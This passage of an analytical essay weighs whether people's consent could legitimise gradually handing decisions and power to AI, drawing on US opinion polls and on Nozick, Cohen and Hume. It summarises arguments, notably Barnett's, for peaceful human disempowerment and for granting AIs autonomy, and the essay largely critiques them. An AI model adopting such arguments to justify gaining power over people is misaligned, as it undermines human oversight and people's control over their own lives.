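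In the same poll, 74 percent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Confidence in government is also low. In a CBS News/YouGov poll from May, two-thirds of adults doubted that government policy would ensure appropriate use of AI (*Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately*, 2026). Labow reports that 39 percent of respondents in AP-NORC's survey trusted neither party to handle AI well, a larger share than trusted either party over the other.

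This distrust may explain why people want outsiders involved. When Gallup asked who should test AI systems for safety before release, 72 percent chose independent experts, 48 percent chose the government and 37 percent chose each company to test its own (Vigers and Lall). Respondents could choose more than one answer, so many who chose independent experts may also have chosen the government.

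## Testing the consent defence against the polls

The consent defence doesn't require people to trust AI companies or the government. It requires them to have agreed to each handoff, and in full it has four premises:

1. People agree to each handoff of a decision to AI.
2. They agree freely.
3. They know enough about what they are agreeing to.
4. If every handoff meets these conditions, the total loss of human power that results is legitimate.

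This version of the consent defence is a reconstruction. Some writers defend letting AI take over much of humanity's power, but the closest published arguments are based on how good the outcomes would be and rely little on individual consent.

Matthew Barnett's *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* defends "peaceful human disempowerment," in which people lose much of their relative wealth and decision-making authority without violence. Barnett compares humanity to the landowning aristocracy, which lost its dominance during the Industrial Revolution although many aristocrats stayed rich. Barnett also argues that sophisticated AIs may deserve freedoms. In a discussion of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, Barnett added that people could live off legally protected property, as retirees do. Another commenter, Ian Turner, asked whether AIs would eventually own all the capital if they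 invested better than people. Even if Barnett is right that people could prosper under this arrangement, that wouldn't mean they had agreed to it.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also argues from results. It says humans are selfish and incompetent, so it could be "a grave mistake" not to hand control to aligned AI, meaning AI that reliably pursues what people want. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) denies that better judgement confers legitimate authority. It says authority is legitimate when a community of equals grants it conditionally, and that in practice the authority would stop being conditional if nobody felt qualified to resist a superintelligent adviser. If that's right, consent matters even where AI decides better than people do.

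### Agreement

At face value, the polls refute the first premise for many important decisions, since fewer than one in ten Americans would let an unsupervised AI decide who gets a job, a loan or parole. The defender's best answer is that people consent by what they do, not by the opinions they express. For example, a tenant who signs a lease has agreed to the rent, even if they tell a pollster that they disapprove of landlords.

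People's behaviour does suggest growing acceptance. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 49 percent of adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from 33 percent in 2024, and that 24 percent used them daily. Pew changed its question in between, from whether people had "ever used" a chatbot to whether they "ever use" one. The old wording also counted people who had tried one once and given up, so the figures probably understate the growth.

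But people can use a tool without letting it make the final decision. The most common use was searching for information (42 percent of adults), and the 20 percent who got medical advice were free to ignore it. Some use is hardly a choice, because search engines put AI summaries above their results. Sixty percent read these summaries, and another 10 percent weren't sure whether they did. Anyone in that last group who had read one hadn't agreed to much by doing so.

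Mateescu, in *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI*, argues that neither passive use nor accepting a platform's general terms authorises an AI agent to act for someone. On Mateescu's account, users must be able to choose what they delegate and take it back. There must also be limits on what the agent may do, and users must be able to reconstruct and contest its actions and keep enough practice to supervise it. The traveller flying to Lisbon might meet these conditions by switching on a booking agent, capping the fare and cancelling any ticket that looks wrong. The first premise is true of handoffs like that one.

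Records of what people type into chatbots could show how common such handoffs are. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines real-world use for "situational disempowerment," which includes acting in ways that don't fit one's own values. It sensibly separates this from deference, since a person can follow an AI's advice and still act on their own values. So counting how often users follow an AI's suggestions wouldn't measure how much power they have lost.

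Chat logs also leave out people who are subject to an AI's decisions but don't use it themselves. When an employer's AI rejects a job applicant, the applicant has no log, because the employer is the user. The philosopher Lazar (2024) writes that people are increasingly subject to power that others exercise through automated systems, including in essential government services. Applying for the job or claiming the benefit is the only thing these people do that could count as consent, and whether it does depends heavily on whether they could have done otherwise.

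### Freedom

No law requires Americans to use chatbots, and about half of them don't. The defender can add that people also feel pressure to own a phone or a bank account, and few would call those choices coerced.

Many people don't feel they have much choice about AI, though. In Pew's June 2025 survey, Kennedy and colleagues found that 57 percent thought they had little or no control over whether AI is used in their lives, while 13 percent thought they had a great deal or quite a bit. Sixty-one percent wanted more control over how AI is used, up from 55 percent in 2024. Since 73 percent would let AI help with daily tasks, at least 34 percent (73 + 61 − 100) both accept some help and want more control. These answers describe feelings, though, and people could feel they have no control over an AI tool, such as a spam filter, without minding that it is used.

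The evidence is stronger for AI use at work. In the Rutgers-led Monitor, 44 percent of employed adults used AI for work and 31 percent said their job requires it. If everyone whose job requires AI does use it, about 70 percent of those who use AI for work are required to. They agreed to take the job, but some of them probably did so before it required AI.

Avoiding AI also gets harder as more organisations adopt it, even if nobody's preferences change. Suppose ten employers each have a similar job to fill, and 100 people each apply to one employer. Sixty-six would rather avoid AI screening, matching the 66 percent who told Rainie and colleagues that they wouldn't want to apply. The other 34 don't mind it.

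If one employer uses AI, the 66 can choose among nine others. If seven do, the 66 compete for three jobs, at 22 people per job, while the 34 can share the other seven, at about five per job. If all ten do, the 66 must accept AI screening or go without work. A researcher who looked only at behaviour might see ten people apply through AI screening in the first case and all 100 in the last, though nobody has changed their mind. This is the weakness of revealed preference, the practice of inferring what people want from what they do.

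The real job market may be closer to the middle case than to the first. WICPA's *73% of employers say they use AI in hiring decisions, survey finds* (2026) reports that 65 percent of hiring managers in a national survey said AI rejects applicants before a human reviews them. But the survey counted managers, not vacancies, so its figures are only a rough guide to how many jobs an applicant could find without AI screening.

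The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that a person's choice is still voluntary when other people's choices have left them with poor options, provided those people acted within their rights. His example is someone who marries the last available partner because everyone they preferred has married someone else. On this view, if each of the ten employers has a right to choose its screening method, the 66 apply voluntarily.

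The socialist philosopher G. A. Cohen objected that this account makes freedom depend on who has a right to do what, so a justly convicted prisoner wouldn't count as forced to stay in prison. His objection seems right. The ten employers may wrong nobody, but that doesn't make an application evidence that the applicant agrees to AI screening.

David Hume raised a similar problem about governments in "Of the Original Contract" (1748). Some philosophers held that people tacitly consent to a government by staying in its territory. Hume replied that a poor peasant who knows no foreign language and lives day to day on small wages has no free choice to leave. He compared the peasant to a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep, who does not consent to the captain's authority merely by not jumping into the sea.

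Some applicants don't mind employers using AI. A woman in her twenties told Pew, "I can't control their methods of hiring, but I can at least apply," and said she didn't care what employers used. The woman who felt she didn't have much of a choice would send the same application, so an employer couldn't tell the two apart.

### Knowledge

People validly consent to many things they barely understand. To consent to taking an antibiotic, a patient needs to know its purpose, main risks and alternatives, but not how it kills bacteria. The defender can say the same of AI, so ignorance of the technology doesn't by itself defeat the third premise.

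This somewhat weakens a result from the Monitor, which asked people to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate. Daily users got 49 percent right, against 48 percent for everyone, although 82 percent of daily users said they understood the basics of how AI works. Random guessing would average 50 percent, though that comparison is unfair if respondents could decline to answer. Katherine Ognyanova, the survey's coauthor, concludes that use seems to raise confidence considerably faster than knowledge. If so, the defender can't count on people learning what they have agreed to simply by using AI.

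Decision subjects may not even know that AI is used in decisions like theirs. In December 2022, Rainie and colleagues found that 61 percent of adults had heard nothing about the use of AI in hiring, and people cannot agree to a practice they have never heard of. That share has probably fallen since, because awareness of AI in general has risen. But an applicant who knows that some employers use AI still may not know whether a particular employer does.

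Disclosure would fix that part of the problem. In the Monitor, 76 percent of respondents said employers should disclose when AI evaluates workers or applicants, and fewer than 6 percent disagreed.

However, no notice could tell an applicant what thousands of such handoffs will add up to. Green, in *How AI Threatens Human Freedom*, argues that choosing a future of complete dependence on AI wouldn't be truly voluntary "in the sense of informed consent." He compares it to people trying to sell themselves into slavery, perhaps without realising it. The comparison holds only if the dependence would be total and irreversible, and nobody knows whether it would be. But that uncertainty doesn't help the consent defence much, because someone who switches on a booking agent is deciding about a flight, and has neither the information nor the occasion to decide about the balance of power between people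 and machines.

### Aggregation

If the first three premises did hold for every handoff, Nozick's theory of justice would give the best reason to think that their combined result was legitimate too. "Whatever arises from a just situation by just steps is itself just," he wrote. In his example, a million basketball fans each pay 25 cents to watch Wilt Chamberlain, who ends up with 250,000 dollars, far more than anyone else has. Every fan paid willingly, so Nozick asks who has grounds to complain. The consent defence applies the same reasoning to AI, which people willingly give decisions rather than money.

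Cohen replied in 1977 that fans who want to see a game may not have thought about the power that so much money gives one man in a society of equals. They can accept the transfer without accepting that power. People who never bought a ticket have to live with that power too, including children not yet born. In the same way, a patient who lets AI read a scan hasn't accepted a health system in which no doctor can overrule the AI.

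Nozick also thought there were limits to what fair transactions can justify. He held that if every water hole in a desert dries up except one, its owner may not charge whatever he likes. A libertarian could therefore object to a series of fair transactions that left people dependent on AI for something they can't live without.

The consent defence depends largely on whether people can undo the result. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses the same test to distinguish permanent disempowerment from ordinary delegation. Cohen's worry about the unborn is much weaker if the next generation can take decisions back. Otherwise, today's users have given away control that also belonged to later generations.

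The competitive pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe can also make each handoff a poor guide to what people want. Suppose two lenders would both rather have staff review every loan. On a ten-point scale, each rates the outcome 8 if both keep their staff and 4 if both automate. If only one automates, it takes the other's customers, and the winner rates that outcome 10 while the loser rates it 1. Each lender is better off automating whatever the other does (10 beats 8, and 4 beats 1), so both agree to automate even though both would have preferred to keep their staff.

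This pressure can start before any AI works alone. *Who's in Charge?* predicts that people will first compete against teams of humans and AI assistants. If those teams win because they are faster, their work could replace other people's even when it fits human values less well.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* doubts that competition is so hard to control, because there are few leading AI companies and states, governments can regulate companies, and rivals who deal with each other repeatedly can sustain cooperation. Mowshowitz thinks that stopping people from deploying AI would be much harder than pausing its development, since nations, firms and individuals would all have to hold back. The more optimistic view gives the consent defence more support, because if people could stop the handoffs together and chose not to, their inaction would be some evidence of consent. If they can't stop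 them, their inaction shows no more consent than staying aboard Hume's ship does.

Adding up approvals can mislead even without competition. Suppose a poll finds that 60 percent of people support letting AI decide loans, 60 percent support it for parole and 60 percent for college admissions. The smallest share that could support all three is

$$\max(0,\; 3 \times 60 - 200) = 0$$

because 180 minus 200 is below zero. Put another way, 40 percent oppose each handoff, and three groups of 40 percent are large enough to include everyone between them. Ten people are enough to show how this could happen.

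| Number of people | Loans | Parole | Admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | support | support | oppose |
| 3 | support | oppose | support |
| 3 | oppose | support | support |
| 1 | oppose | oppose | oppose |

In the table, six of the ten people support each handoff, but nobody supports all three. With the same level of support for each handoff, as many as 60 percent could support all three, or about 22 percent if the answers were unrelated (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). Real answers surely overlap far more than those in the table, since someone who trusts AI with loans is likely to trust it with admissions, but measuring that overlap requires each respondent's full set of answers. Pew's dataset from its 2022 hiring survey would allow this calculation for the questions in that survey.

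For each of the five decisions, fewer than one in ten people in the Monitor would let AI make the final decision unsupervised. The published percentages are therefore enough to show that fewer than one in ten would allow all five.

### Limits on both sides

Answering a poll doesn't give or refuse consent. Someone who tells Pew that they favour or oppose AI in hiring hasn't given or refused any employer permission to use it. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, argue that theorists often confuse legitimacy with public acceptance. Legitimacy concerns what entitles those who control an automated system to make its decisions, and a company could run a popular system without being entitled to. Conversely, an elected legislature might have the authority to let AI check benefit claims even if most voters disliked the idea, but its authority would come from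 the election and not from each claimant's consent.

A majority also can't consent for a dissenter. If nine patients in ten agreed to let AI order the waiting list, the tenth still wouldn't have agreed. The same limit applies to critics of AI. The 71 percent who opposed AI making the final hiring decision in 2022 can't refuse on behalf of the 7 percent who favoured it.

People may also change their minds about a hypothetical case once they have lived with the real one. So far, there is little evidence that using AI makes people like it more. Younger adults use it more than older ones, as Gottfried and colleagues found, but they are no less wary of it. In the Monitor, 48 percent of daily users were worried about AI, compared with half of all adults. These figures compare different people at one moment, and most of the use they cover is assistance rather than final decisions. To learn whether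 experience makes AI's final decisions more acceptable, pollsters would have to question the same people before and after an employer, bank or hospital started letting AI make such decisions.
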